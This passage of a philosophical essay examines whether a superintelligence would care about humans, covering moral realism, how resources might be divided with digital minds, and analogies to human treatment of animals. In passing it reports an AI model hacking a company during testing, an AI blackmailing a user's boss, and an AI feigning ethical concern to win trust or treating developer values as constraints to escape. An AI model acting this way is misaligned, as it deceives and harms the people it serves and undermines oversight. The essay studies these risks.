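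The second argument comes from *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019), which raises moral realism as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It depends on *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence knows them, internalism seems to guarantee that it will want to act on them.

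Moral realism and internalism both have substantial support among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism. They were split on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% for *externalism*, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and not mind doing it. If the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to be externalists. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

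Dung accepts the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument and still denies that it helps. Internalism defines what counts as a moral judgement, so we can't use it to predict what will happen inside a system that learns ethics. An amoralist professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to act on them. Strong internalists can accept that such a person exists, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Similarly, defining a bachelor as an unmarried man doesn't stop a bachelor from marrying, but we can't call him a bachelor afterwards.

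An internalist could say that an unmoved AI has failed to understand something, and so isn't fully superintelligent. That would be little comfort, because the AI could be just as good at engineering or strategy without that understanding. Forethought also argues that if moral knowledge does motivate, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to acquire it. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would have the same reason to avoid any inquiry it expected to change its goals.

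### An expert in ethics that gives ethics no weight

Suppose a superintelligence's only final goal is to calculate pi, and its computers need cooling. It can cool them with a river that supplies 40,000 people with drinking water, or with air, which is slightly less effective. Let *G*, its progress with pi, be 100 if it takes the river and 99 if it uses air. Let *H*, the effect on human welfare, be −40 if it takes the river and 0 if it uses air.

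A townswoman asks the AI whether taking the river would be wrong. It says yes, gives the utilitarian, Kantian and contractualist reasons, and answers her objections better than any philosopher could. It then takes the river, because it chooses the option with the highest *G* + *wH*, and *w*, its weight on human welfare (*H*), is zero. The river therefore scores 100 and air scores 99.

The AI already knows how many people will go thirsty and what that will be like for them. If *w* were above 0.025, it would choose air, because 100 − 40*w* would then be less than 99. But another lecture on ethics could at most improve its estimate of *H*, which would not change *w*. The townspeople would do better to threaten its electricity supply, since that would lower the *G* it could expect from taking the river.

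Philosophers would describe this AI in different ways, though the town loses its water whichever description is right. An externalist could say that it sincerely thinks the act is wrong but doesn't care. A strong internalist would say that it uses the word "wrong" the way an atheist might use "sin", to report what others believe. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it can derive moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and can revise them when they conflict. This AI might derive and revise principles well, but it doesn't intend to act on them.

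Questioning the AI beforehand wouldn't have helped much, since an AI that cared about the town could have given the same answers. The AI being questioned might even have used its skill in ethics to win the town's trust. How well an AI discusses ethics is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once it no longer has to please anyone.

### What a moral superintelligence might ask of humans

Even if a superintelligence found the moral truths and acted on them, humans could still get less than they want. Showing that moral truths exist, and that a superintelligence would find them and be motivated by them, would not show what those truths are. They might rank some AIs above humans, but even without such a ranking, they might not favor what humans want.

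For example, Forethought notes that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. If their suffering matters as much as many philosophers suspect, a moral superintelligence might close most of the world's poultry farms whether or not people agreed. It might also have unwelcome views about what is good for people. Forethought points out that a life designed purely for pleasure could come to resemble a uniform state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left. Someone who values friendship or achievement might not want to live that way, even if pleasure turned out to be the only good. More generally, Forethought expects that if moral realism is true, most people would find the correct morality very weird.

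A moral AI also might not be obedient. According to Sekatskaya, it would have a duty to disobey its developers if their instructions conflicted with the moral truths it had found. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, want machines to be superhuman in ethics as well as cognition for the sake of safety, but they ask whether such machines would end up policing human values, which might make people safer but less free.

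In the most extreme case, ending the human species would be the right thing to do. Müller and Cannon say that we should then probably not call this outcome a risk, and Dung says that we probably ought not to resist it. A work published by Oxford University Press argues that, to be reliably friendly, a superintelligence might have to know from its own experience what it is like to have goals and relationships that can go well or badly, which would make it a rational agent. It concludes that if the values of rational agents converge on something to which humans are irrelevant, trying to build a friendly AI could leave people worse off than not trying.

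This is only a possibility, and no one has shown that moral truth is so unfavorable to humans. Killing humans for trivial gains is wrong under nearly every moral theory people defend today, so it is quite plausible that moral truths, if there are any, require some concern for humans. It is much less certain that they require enough concern for humans to get what they would choose for themselves.

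### Concern that comes from origins

An AI might also come to care about humans without discovering any moral truths, just as most parents love their children without reasoning their way to it. Sekatskaya describes an evolutionary account in which people have a moral sense because it helped small groups of clever primates cooperate and raise children who needed a lot of care. Language models have no such history, but they learn from human writing, which is full of moral judgements, and companies then train them to be helpful. Sekatskaya thinks this could give an AI something like a human moral sense. Unlike the argument from moral truth, this argument is about what causes moral concern, so it could succeed even if anti-realists are right.

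Sekatskaya adds that different evolutionary lines often reach the same solution, as when sharks and dolphins both became streamlined. Any intelligent social species, for example, would probably adopt a rule against killing members of its own group. But a society of AIs could adopt that rule and count only AIs as members. Sekatskaya also says this kind of convergence depends on cooperation continuing to benefit everyone involved, and a superintelligence might soon have little to gain from cooperating with humans.

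In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues from evolution that fears of a domineering AI are misplaced. Animals had to compete for food and other resources, so natural selection favoured those that fought for them. Heylighen traces pecking orders, wars and coups to this competition. Developers and users, by contrast, keep the AI systems they find useful, which favours submissive and even sycophantic ones. An AI also does not have to maintain a body, and it just stops if the power fails.

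This is a good reason not to expect an AI to want power for the reasons kings did. Bostrom warns against a similar mistake. The covers of old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though aliens would share human tastes. But the point also applies to kindness. An AI never had to care for children, just as it never had to compete for food, so any pity it has must come from its training.

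An AI also doesn't need a drive to dominate to harm people. The AI in the river example didn't hate the town or want to rule it. The OpenAI model that, according to CBS News, hacked another company during testing had no evolved desire for conquest either. Heylighen gives a more everyday example of an AI that, trying only to help a user keep their job, looks for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss. He expects safeguards to prevent such obvious wrongs, but they would have to work against an AI that was pursuing its task competently.

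Heylighen's deeper objection to the orthogonality thesis is that real intelligence requires values. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, far too many to check, and the real world is much more complicated. Any intelligent system therefore needs a sense of what is relevant. Language models acquire theirs from human writing, along with the writers' values. Heylighen argues that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

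Dung says critics of orthogonality would have to show this kind of connection, where some abilities depend on having certain goals. But the sense of relevance need not be humane. Chess programs also have to ignore most possible sequences of moves, and they beat every human player without any human values. A system can also use values it doesn't share, just as novelists write convincing murderers because they know what a murderer would find relevant.

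Besides training AI on human text, companies use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system practises a task and developers reward success according to a formula they choose. Dung points out that a system can learn to score well on almost any such formula, however pointless. Some programs that play video games have learned to go round in circles forever because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a superintelligence's full range of abilities with such arbitrary rewards. Heylighen's argument is therefore more convincing for models that stay close to human text than for those that owe most of their skill to reinforcement learning. Heylighen also makes an exception for AIs that copy themselves. If the copies varied and competed, they could evolve values that conflicted with human ones, and might compete with people for electricity.

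If training did make an AI care about humans, the AI might later be able to remove that concern by rewriting itself. Sekatskaya compares this to a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. Someone who cares about babies will refuse the pill even for a reward, because she judges the offer by the values she has now. Häggström's paperclip maximiser rejects ecosystems as a new goal for the same reason. Judging changes by current values would therefore protect a good goal as well as shield a bad one from moral argument. It might protect even a trace of kindness, if the AI had it before it could rewrite itself.

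Developers would still have to build concern for humans into the AI. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three routes from intelligence to benevolence, including one through lasting benevolent dispositions, and judged them insufficient or unlikely to work without deliberate design. Sekatskaya doubts that developers can instil such concern by threatening to retrain or delete an AI that disagrees with them, because it would learn to treat their values as constraints to escape. In Sekatskaya's view, an AI will keep human values only if it identifies with those values and people accept it as an agent in its own right. Heylighen sees no self in today's models that could resent such treatment, and would rely on better training and safeguards.

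## What equal concern would mean for the division of resources

Even if a superintelligence came to have equal concern for humans and all other beings, through moral argument or training, humans couldn't tell from this how much they would get. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. A parent who loved both children equally could choose either the city, where Parfit puts the healthy child's welfare at 20 and the other's at 10, or the suburb, where he puts them at 25 and 9.

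A superintelligence might have to choose in the same way between humans and *digital minds*, meaning AIs whose lives can go well or badly for them. If digital minds never exist, humans would have to share resources only with animals. The choice becomes difficult if digital minds do exist and gain more from resources than humans can.

### Five ways to divide a fixed stock

A *total utilitarian* chooses the option with the larger total welfare, so she moves to the suburb (34 against 30). She treats people equally in the sense that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it. But she would also prefer a society in which Anna has 1 unit and Bob has 100 to one in which each has 20, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025).

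*Prioritarians* think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Parfit compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. A simple version adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so that each extra unit counts for less the more someone already has. The suburb still scores higher on this measure, at 8 against about 7.6. A prioritarian who chose the city would have to favour the worse off more strongly than this measure does.

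A parent who follows *maximin* tries to raise the worst-off as far as possible, and so chooses the city, where the worse-off child has 10 instead of 9. Defenders of *sufficiency*, such as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, want everyone to have enough and don't mind if some then have more. They would choose the city if 10 was enough and 9 was not. A parent who believed in *equal shares* would spend the same on each child, however much each benefited.

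Suppose equal numbers of humans and digital minds have 1,001 units of resources to divide. Each resource unit produces 1 unit of welfare if it goes to humans or 1,000 if it goes to digital minds, however much each group already has. A total utilitarian would give humans nothing, since moving a resource unit from them to the digital minds always adds 999 units of welfare to the total.

For the prioritarian division, let *h* be the fraction that goes to humans. The sum of square roots is proportional to

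√*h* + √(1,000(1 − *h*)).

Total welfare is largest when a tiny transfer in either direction no longer changes it, which happens when (1 − *h*)/*h* = 1,000. So *h* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Under maximin, the groups must be equally well off, because otherwise a transfer could help the worse-off one. That requires *h* = 1,000(1 − *h*), so humans get 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The sufficiency result in the table is based on the assumption that each group needs 100 units of welfare and that the remaining resources go wherever they produce the most welfare.

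| Rule | Humans' share | Humans' welfare | Digital minds' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 0% | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Prioritarianism (square roots) | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Sufficiency | 10% | 100 | 901,000 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 500.5 | 500,500 |
| Maximin | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The allocations at both ends of this table are hard to accept. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagines a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian with a fixed sum to divide would give more of it to the pleasure-wizard, so the disabled man would be worse off both because of his disability and because of his smaller income. Humans are in the disabled man's position relative to the digital minds. But Sen also objects that maximin ignores how much others lose and how many of them there are. In the example, going from equal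 shares to maximin doubles human welfare but eliminates 99.8% of the digital minds' welfare.

Prioritarians could end up almost anywhere in between. Suppose the moral value of an extra unit of welfare falls in proportion to 1/*w*ᵏ, where *w* is the welfare the recipient already has. The best division then satisfies

(1 − *h*)/*h* = 1,000^((1 − *k*)/*k*).

The square-root version corresponds to *k* = ½. Humans get half if *k* is 1 and about 97% if *k* is 2. As *k* grows without limit, the amount they get approaches 99.9%, their share under maximin. Parfit says we can only use our judgement about how much priority to give the worse off, so humanity's share could depend on a number that nobody knows how to derive.

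Rawls proposed asking what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they were going to be. Here, they would not know whether they were going to be human or digital. If there were as many humans as digital minds, a total utilitarian division would give them an even chance of nothing or a splendid life, and many would refuse that gamble. If there were a thousand digital minds for every human, the chance of getting nothing would be about 0.1%, and more people might accept. Sen doubts that anyone can say precisely what people would choose behind the veil.

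### What should be equal

The answers these rules give also depend on what is measured. The philosopher Bernard Williams, writing about Sen in the London Review of Books, points out that equal rations of food don't nourish people equally, because people differ in weight, age and health. Rawls measured how well off people are by their income, liberties and other all-purpose means, not by their welfare. Sen notes that Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off would therefore give the disabled man neither more nor less because of his disability. By the same reasoning, Rawls's principle would give humans half the stock in the example, whereas maximin applied to welfare would give them nearly all of it.

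If equality is measured by resources rather than happiness, nobody has to subsidise other people's expensive tastes. Sen mentions people who need champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with a sandwich and beer. A digital mind might see human housing and food as similarly expensive tastes, though humans didn't choose to have bodies that need them.

Measuring welfare creates a different danger for humans. Sen supposes that the disabled man has a jolly disposition, so he is as happy as anyone else. His claim to extra help then disappears, though he still can't get about. A superintelligence that measured only happiness could likewise reduce what it owed humans by making them content with very little. Sen proposes equalising basic *capabilities* instead, meaning what people are able to do and be. This would protect humans better, because someone who can't move around lacks a basic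 capability even if he is cheerful.

### Why digital minds might gain more from resources

Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong property rights, proposed a more extreme version of the pleasure-wizard in 1974. His "utility monster" gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose, so utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but noted that a population can easily be millions of times larger.

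Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could one day build *super-beneficiaries*, their term for beings that are superhumanly efficient at getting well-being out of resources. Such a being could have a stronger claim to resources than a human without having a higher moral status, because it could have more to gain from them. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could come to have such claims.

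Several of these depend on cheap hardware. Digital minds could be quick to copy, and they would not need housing or clean air. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. If each of those months were also eight or nine times as good as a human month, the energy would do about 1,000 times as much good, as in the worked example. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting many years of experience into one, although more speed would take more hardware.

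Engineers could also design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human pain, without the boredom that dulls human enjoyment. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal matters that much.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also try to give them superhumanly strong wishes, but it is unclear how to compare the strength of different beings' wishes. If friendship, knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, digital minds might have more of those than humans do. It would also be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced welfare most efficiently. If welfare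 grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, the best use of resources would be vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones.

Some of these routes are more convincing than others. Many people would deny that a being gains anything from the existence of fourteen stars, and the evolutionary argument about pleasure is speculative. Low living costs are harder to dismiss, because they matter on almost any theory of welfare. All nine routes assume that digital minds can have welfare. If they can, the conclusion holds as long as at least one route works.

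### When digital minds outnumber humans

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two cases: a single digital mind that might gain more from resources than one human, and a great many ordinary digital minds that might together gain more than humanity. Only the single mind resembles Nozick's utility monster, while a billion digital minds that each needed a little electricity would be more like a billion poor people.

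The distinction matters for the five rules. Suppose there are a million digital minds for every human, each still a thousand times as efficient. With equal shares per head, humans would get about a millionth of the stock. Even maximin, the most generous rule to humans when numbers were equal, would give them only about 0.1%, because bringing a million digital minds up to a human's level of welfare takes as much as supporting a thousand humans.

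A prioritarian could avoid this by giving extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. With square roots, humans would then keep their 0.1% no matter how many digital minds there were. But someone would have to decide which groups count, and digital minds of a thousand different designs could object to being counted as only one group.

People often propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a remedy if AI takes their jobs. Shulman and Bostrom show that if digital minds had an equal right to the payment and kept multiplying, it would fall below what a human needs to live. A government could instead give equal weight to each recipient's benefit, but it would then spend most of the money on digital minds, because the sum that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

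One answer is to limit the copying of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to put up enough money to support each child. If such limits would be fair for humans, similar ones could be fair for digital minds.

### A small reserved share

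Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that would leave humans with a tiny fraction of a very large stock. They compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get everything.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that benefit far more from resources than humans do, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By the standard of total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may also be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew a trillionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 million times everything people own today.

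The 99.99% follows if welfare is proportional to resources, but the 90% depends on how quickly human welfare levels off as wealth grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth raises human welfare by one step. After trillionfold growth, humans would rise 12 steps under A and 8 under C, so C would bring only two thirds of the gain. Wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰ for C to bring 90% of the gain. Shulman and Bostrom's figure therefore requires human welfare to level off faster, which is plausible for people with ordinary bodies and lifespans but less plausible for people who want to become digital. Even two thirds of the gain would be far more than humans have ever had.

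A strict total utilitarian would still have no reason to grant humans the 0.01% once they were powerless, since digital minds could get more welfare out of it. Shulman and Bostrom mostly argue for agreeing to C in advance. Such an agreement would insure against moral error, accommodate people's different values, and give both sides something they can accept. They acknowledge that it is harder to keep one side from trampling the other later, and suggest creating a large majority of flourishing digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. This raises the question of whether it is right to design minds to consent. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good results.

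### Replacing humans

The examples so far assume that the digital minds already exist. A superintelligence could also decide who comes to exist, and if it counted possible beings equally with existing ones, it might favour replacing humans. Suppose a human has a welfare of 100 and the same resources could support ten new digital minds with a welfare of 10,000 each. Replacing the human would raise total welfare from 100 to 100,000, average welfare from 100 to 10,000, and the sum of the square roots of welfare from 10 to 1,000. Even maximin offers little protection, because if humans are the worst-off, a world without them has a higher minimum welfare.

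Digital minds could replace humans without killing anyone if humans had fewer children in each generation while digital minds took over the resources. Anyone who objects has to explain what is wrong with this when every individual, human or digital, has a good life.

One reply is that morality concerns the good of particular people, and that nobody loses by never being born. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this *person-affecting* view, people have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and they have a duty not to if it would harm existing people. But the strict form of the view also implies that people have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

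The strict view protects existing humans better than it protects humanity's long-term survival, because it gives no reason to make sure that there are any humans in 300 years. Those people don't exist yet either. Once super-beneficiaries exist, their good counts like anyone else's, so someone who held this view could oppose creating them and still have to share resources with them afterwards. A milder view, which gives existing beings some extra weight, avoids the conclusion about climate change, but a large enough gain to new minds could outweigh that extra weight.

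People who believe in moral rights reply that it is wrong to kill someone or take their property just because the total would be higher. Shulman and Bostrom note that many such theories treat giving away one's own wealth as admirable but not required, and forbid giving away other people's. A superintelligence that accepted this would let humans keep their lives and property. But it might have no duty to share what nobody yet owns, such as other planets or the sunlight that misses Earth. Those resources could eventually far exceed everything humans have now.

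Humans might also claim a right to favour their own species, as states favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to defend racial oppression. They add that a person may be closer to an AI they work with every day than to a stranger on another continent. Relying on the claim would also be dangerous for humans, since AIs could use the same principle to favour other AIs.

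### Redistribution among humans

Even if humanity as a whole received plenty, equal concern could leave some people with less than they have now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a handful of men own as much as the poorest half of the world's population. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth 1/*y* to someone with income *y*, and so 100 times as much to a person with $1,000 a year as to a person with $100,000.

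Moving $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer one would lower the richer person's welfare by about 0.01 units and raise the poorer person's by about 0.69. An impartial ruler would therefore make the transfer and, if transfers cost nothing, would continue until the two incomes were equal. In practice, redistribution can shrink total income, and Sen explains that a utilitarian would then stop where the next transfer would reduce the losers' welfare by as much as it raised the gainers'. That point is far off in this example, where the first dollar would be worth moving even if 98 cents of it were wasted. Prioritarians have a further reason to move it, since they give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

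Frankfurt doubted this argument for equality. The New Rambler's *Why Equality Matters*, a review of his work, supports him on two points. Even if people tire of each thing they buy, they may not tire of money, because it can always buy something else. People also probably differ in how much they gain from an extra dollar. Human governments can rarely measure these differences, which gives them a reason to treat people alike. A superintelligence might be able to measure them, and might find that some millionaires gain so much from their money that they should keep it. Carter's idea of opacity respect might give it a reason not to act on that finding.

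Rawls would allow some inequality if it helped the worst-off. For example, surgeons could earn three times as much as other people if too few would train for less. But if AIs performed all the operations, nobody would have to pay people more to become surgeons, and this defence of high incomes would no longer apply.

Nozick objects to redistribution on the grounds that wealth already belongs to the people who made it, bought it or received it as a gift, and a just ruler has to consider how they got it. This is a moral claim, so it could bind a superintelligence whether or not respecting property was in its own interest. Parfit responds by imagining that manna falls from the sky and happens to land mostly on a few people. It seems far-fetched that they own it just because it fell on them. He then asks whether fertile soil or inborn talent is so different, since nobody deserves those either.

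Much of the wealth in a world with superintelligence might seem like manna to humans. If AIs did nearly all the work, most people could not say they had earned their share. The AIs' owners could claim what the AIs produced, but that claim is hard to defend if AIs count equally with humans, because owning them would resemble owning slaves. Nozick's view might then protect people's present houses and savings but give them little claim to the new wealth, which the AIs could say they had made.

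People could also object that nobody asked for their consent. A rich woman who would gladly give half her fortune to the poor may still resent a machine that takes it from her. Her complaint would be weaker if she had agreed to the scheme or voted in an election that produced it. Saying that she would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance does not answer her complaint, because she never actually agreed.

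Another objection would remain even if everyone liked their share. *Relational egalitarians* care less about who has what than about whether people live together as equals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them object to any power without accountability or democratic control. A superintelligence that nobody could question or remove would treat adults somewhat like children with a fair-minded parent, even if it divided everything perfectly. Humans who care about governing themselves might reasonably prefer a less equal division that they had chosen.

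But self-government would not necessarily secure humans a large share. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could control taxes, welfare payments and the property system by majority vote if they had equal political rights and greatly outnumbered humans. A constitution might require a mind and its copies to share a single vote. That would stop digital minds from winning elections by copying themselves, but it would not stop humans from being outvoted by distinct digital minds, each with as good a claim to a vote as any human.

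## What looking down on humans could lead to: use, neglect or protective care

People rank animals below themselves, and a superintelligence that ranked humans below AIs could treat humans in any of three ways that people treat animals. It might *use* them, as farmers use pigs. It might *neglect* them, harming them as a side effect of unrelated projects, as people harm hedgehogs by building roads through their habitat. Or it might give them *protective care*, as people do with pets and small children, and decide for itself what was good for them.

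### How one ranking leads to three kinds of treatment

A superintelligence might give human welfare a hundredth of the weight it gives AI welfare. It would then go ahead with a project whenever the change in AI welfare, plus a hundredth of the change in human welfare, was above zero.

| Project | Effect on AIs | Effect on humans | AI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal experiments on human brains (use) | +50 | −1,000 | +40 |
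| Covering farmland with solar panels (neglect) | +5 | −100 | +4 |
| Running hospitals for humans (care) | −1 | +1,000 | +9 |

This AI would do all three. If it gave humans equal weight, it would still run the hospitals, but it would drop the experiments, which would score −950, and the solar panels, which would score −95. The ranking matters a great deal, but whether humans end up as experimental subjects or as patients also depends on what the AI can get out of them, what they are in the way of, and how few resources it needs to help them.

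People can also change how they treat a species without changing its rank. Whalers once hunted the sei whale. Under international protection its numbers rose from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s to about 45,000 in 2026, according to Alsumaria's *هل يواجه كوكب الأرض انقراضا جماعيا جديدا*, though hardly anyone had come to see the whales as equals. Affection doesn't fully explain how people treat animals either. In Current Affairs' *Why Factory Farming is a Moral Atrocity* (2024), the animal welfare specialist Lewis Bollard offers rabbits as a counterexample to the idea that people spare animals that are cute, clever or popular as pets. People keep rabbits as pets and also farm them for meat.

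Use and care can go together. TABLE, which publishes on debates about food, notes that farm animals rely on people for feed, shelter and safety from predators, and that many could not thrive in the wild after generations of selective breeding. It describes an argument that this dependence gives people a special duty to them. Humans who relied on a superintelligence for food and electricity would be in its care in the same sense, whatever else it did with them.

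### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

In 1751 David Hume imagined a species in something close to the position humans would be in with a superintelligent AI. It lived among people and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them regret provoking it. Hume wrote that people would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but would owe them no justice (quoted in full in Zagorac, 2015, *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*). The creatures would have no rights or property, and would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

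Hume reached this conclusion because he thought of justice as a set of rules that people keep for their usefulness. Nobody would need property if everything were abundant, and a side that could take whatever it liked without ever suffering for it would gain nothing from rules about ownership. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Annette Baier reads Hume as restricting true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape the conventions that duties of justice come from.

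Hume ranks benevolence among the highest human merits in *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*, a modernised edition of the same book, and calls the power to shelter inferiors the only real privilege of high position. He tells of the Athenian statesman Pericles, who overheard friends at his deathbed listing his victories and told them they had left out the best thing about him, which was that no citizen had ever worn mourning because of him.

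But kindness gives the weaker party no rights to insist on. Hume's creatures are like a guest in a friend's spare room. The guest may live more comfortably than the tenant next door, but without a lease to show a judge, the guest can only plead if the friend wants the room back.

Zagorac finds this protection insufficient for several reasons. Hume says that people are "naturally very limited" in kindness, so they may feel for everyone and still help only those close to them. Helping is also optional, with a few exceptions such as a father's duty to his children. It makes a person more admirable, but someone who doesn't help breaks no rule. Hume's account doesn't determine which of the creatures' interests count, and under it we owe them nothing when those interests conflict with ours. Gentle treatment also leaves the imbalance of power unchanged.

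Sincere kindness can also go wrong. Zagorac recounts a story from the philosopher Michael Ridge about travellers in an advanced spaceship who find rational beings on a planet heading for ecological disaster. The travellers can take the inhabitants to another planet where life would be just as good. The inhabitants refuse to go, so the travellers move them by force, convinced they are doing good. They may be right about the disaster, but Hume's account includes no safeguard for when the kind party is mistaken.

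Martha Nussbaum raises a different objection, arguing that Hume's criteria exclude people with disabilities, women and animals from justice. Hume said that women were usually able to break the men's tyranny, which suggests how a group can gain the protection of justice. If it finds a way to make its resentment felt, the stronger party has a reason to treat it fairly. But a group that never finds a way remains unprotected, which is a strange result for a theory of justice because these are the people who need justice most.

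Brian Barry pointed out that humans would be the weaker species if they met one with much more advanced technology. He thought that on Hume's view justice would then immediately cease to apply, even between humans. That seems too strong, because people living under a superintelligence could still hurt and help each other. They would therefore still have a use for promises and property among themselves, unless the AI took things so often that owning them was pointless.

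Hume makes one claim about what the strong owe the weak and another about what will restrain the strong. Many people would reject the claim about what is owed, since robbing someone who can't hit back seems more unjust than robbing someone who can. The claim about restraint could still be true, and it may even be too hopeful about AI, because Hume thought kindness came from sympathy, which he considered part of human nature and which an AI might lack.

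### The human record with animals

Humans slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The total was 1.85% higher than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives two estimates of the number of farmed fish in a year, 77 billion and 124 billion. It also reports that most farm animals live on factory farms.

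People do this even though many of them believe animals feel pain. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a 2018 survey in which between 62% and 79% of Americans, Brazilians, Indians and Russians agreed that animals used for food feel pain about as much as humans do. In many places, abusing an animal can lead to one to ten years in prison, but the laws typically exempt farm animals. Our World in Data reports that most people in surveys worldwide find common farming practices unacceptable, even in places where people eat a lot of meat. A superintelligence might likewise disapprove of what its own industries did to humans but let those industries continue.

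Neglect has different victims, often ones that few people have heard of. Many of the snails, mussels and clams that live around hot springs on the ocean floor, as deep as 5,000 metres, were unknown to science until about ten years ago. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026) reports that deep-sea mining now puts 125 of 201 assessed species at risk. The mining companies are after minerals, so how they rank these animals hardly matters.

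Being popular does not protect a species much. Almost everyone likes penguins, but IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) projects that the loss of sea ice will halve the emperor penguin population by the 2080s. (IUCN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, keeps the Red List of threatened species.) People would pay something to save the penguins, but so far they have not been willing to pay what it would cost to stop warming the climate. Affection has even harmed the desert rain frog. According to ABC Color, a viral video of its odd call increased demand for the frogs as pets, when diamond mining was already destroying their habitat.

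Alsumaria reported that the Red List covered 180,090 species in December 2026, and that 50,633 of them (28%) faced extinction. ABC Color's report on the July edition counted 951 species as extinct, including 83 that had died out only in the wild. The true number is probably higher, since scientists have yet to assess most species. Some of the losses came about very indirectly. The Guardian's *Species’ ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction* lists five Australian marsupials newly confirmed as extinct, probably because they were eaten by feral cats and foxes, which people had brought to Australia.

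Deliberate care works. Euronews' *La ballena sei y el orix árabe salen del peligro de extinción* (2026) reports that the conservation status of the Arabian oryx and the sei whale has improved. The numbat, a small striped marsupial, was down to about 300 animals before Australians began breeding it in captivity and controlling predators, and there are now 2,000 to 3,000. But they live on 0.04% of the land they once occupied. Conservation budgets are small too. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University, put the world's spending on biodiversity in 2019 at $124–143 billion, or roughly 0.15% of world output, and estimated that protecting it properly would cost more than $700 billion a year.

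Animals that people use can be extremely numerous and live badly, while animals that people protect may live well in a tiny part of their old range. Humans could likewise survive without getting a good share of resources.

### Whether people rank by intelligence or by species

Intelligence plainly gives humans the power to dominate animals, but it is less clear that people think they are entitled to do so because they are smarter. This matters for the common argument that a smarter AI would dominate humans because humans dominate animals by being smarter.

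Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested this in *Humans First* (2022), six studies with 2,217 participants in total. They asked people to choose between helping humans and helping animals, and varied how mentally capable each was. Most participants put the humans first even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities, so their choices depended mostly on species. When everything else was the same, participants gave more weight to more capable individuals, but ability mattered more when they were judging animals than when they were judging humans.

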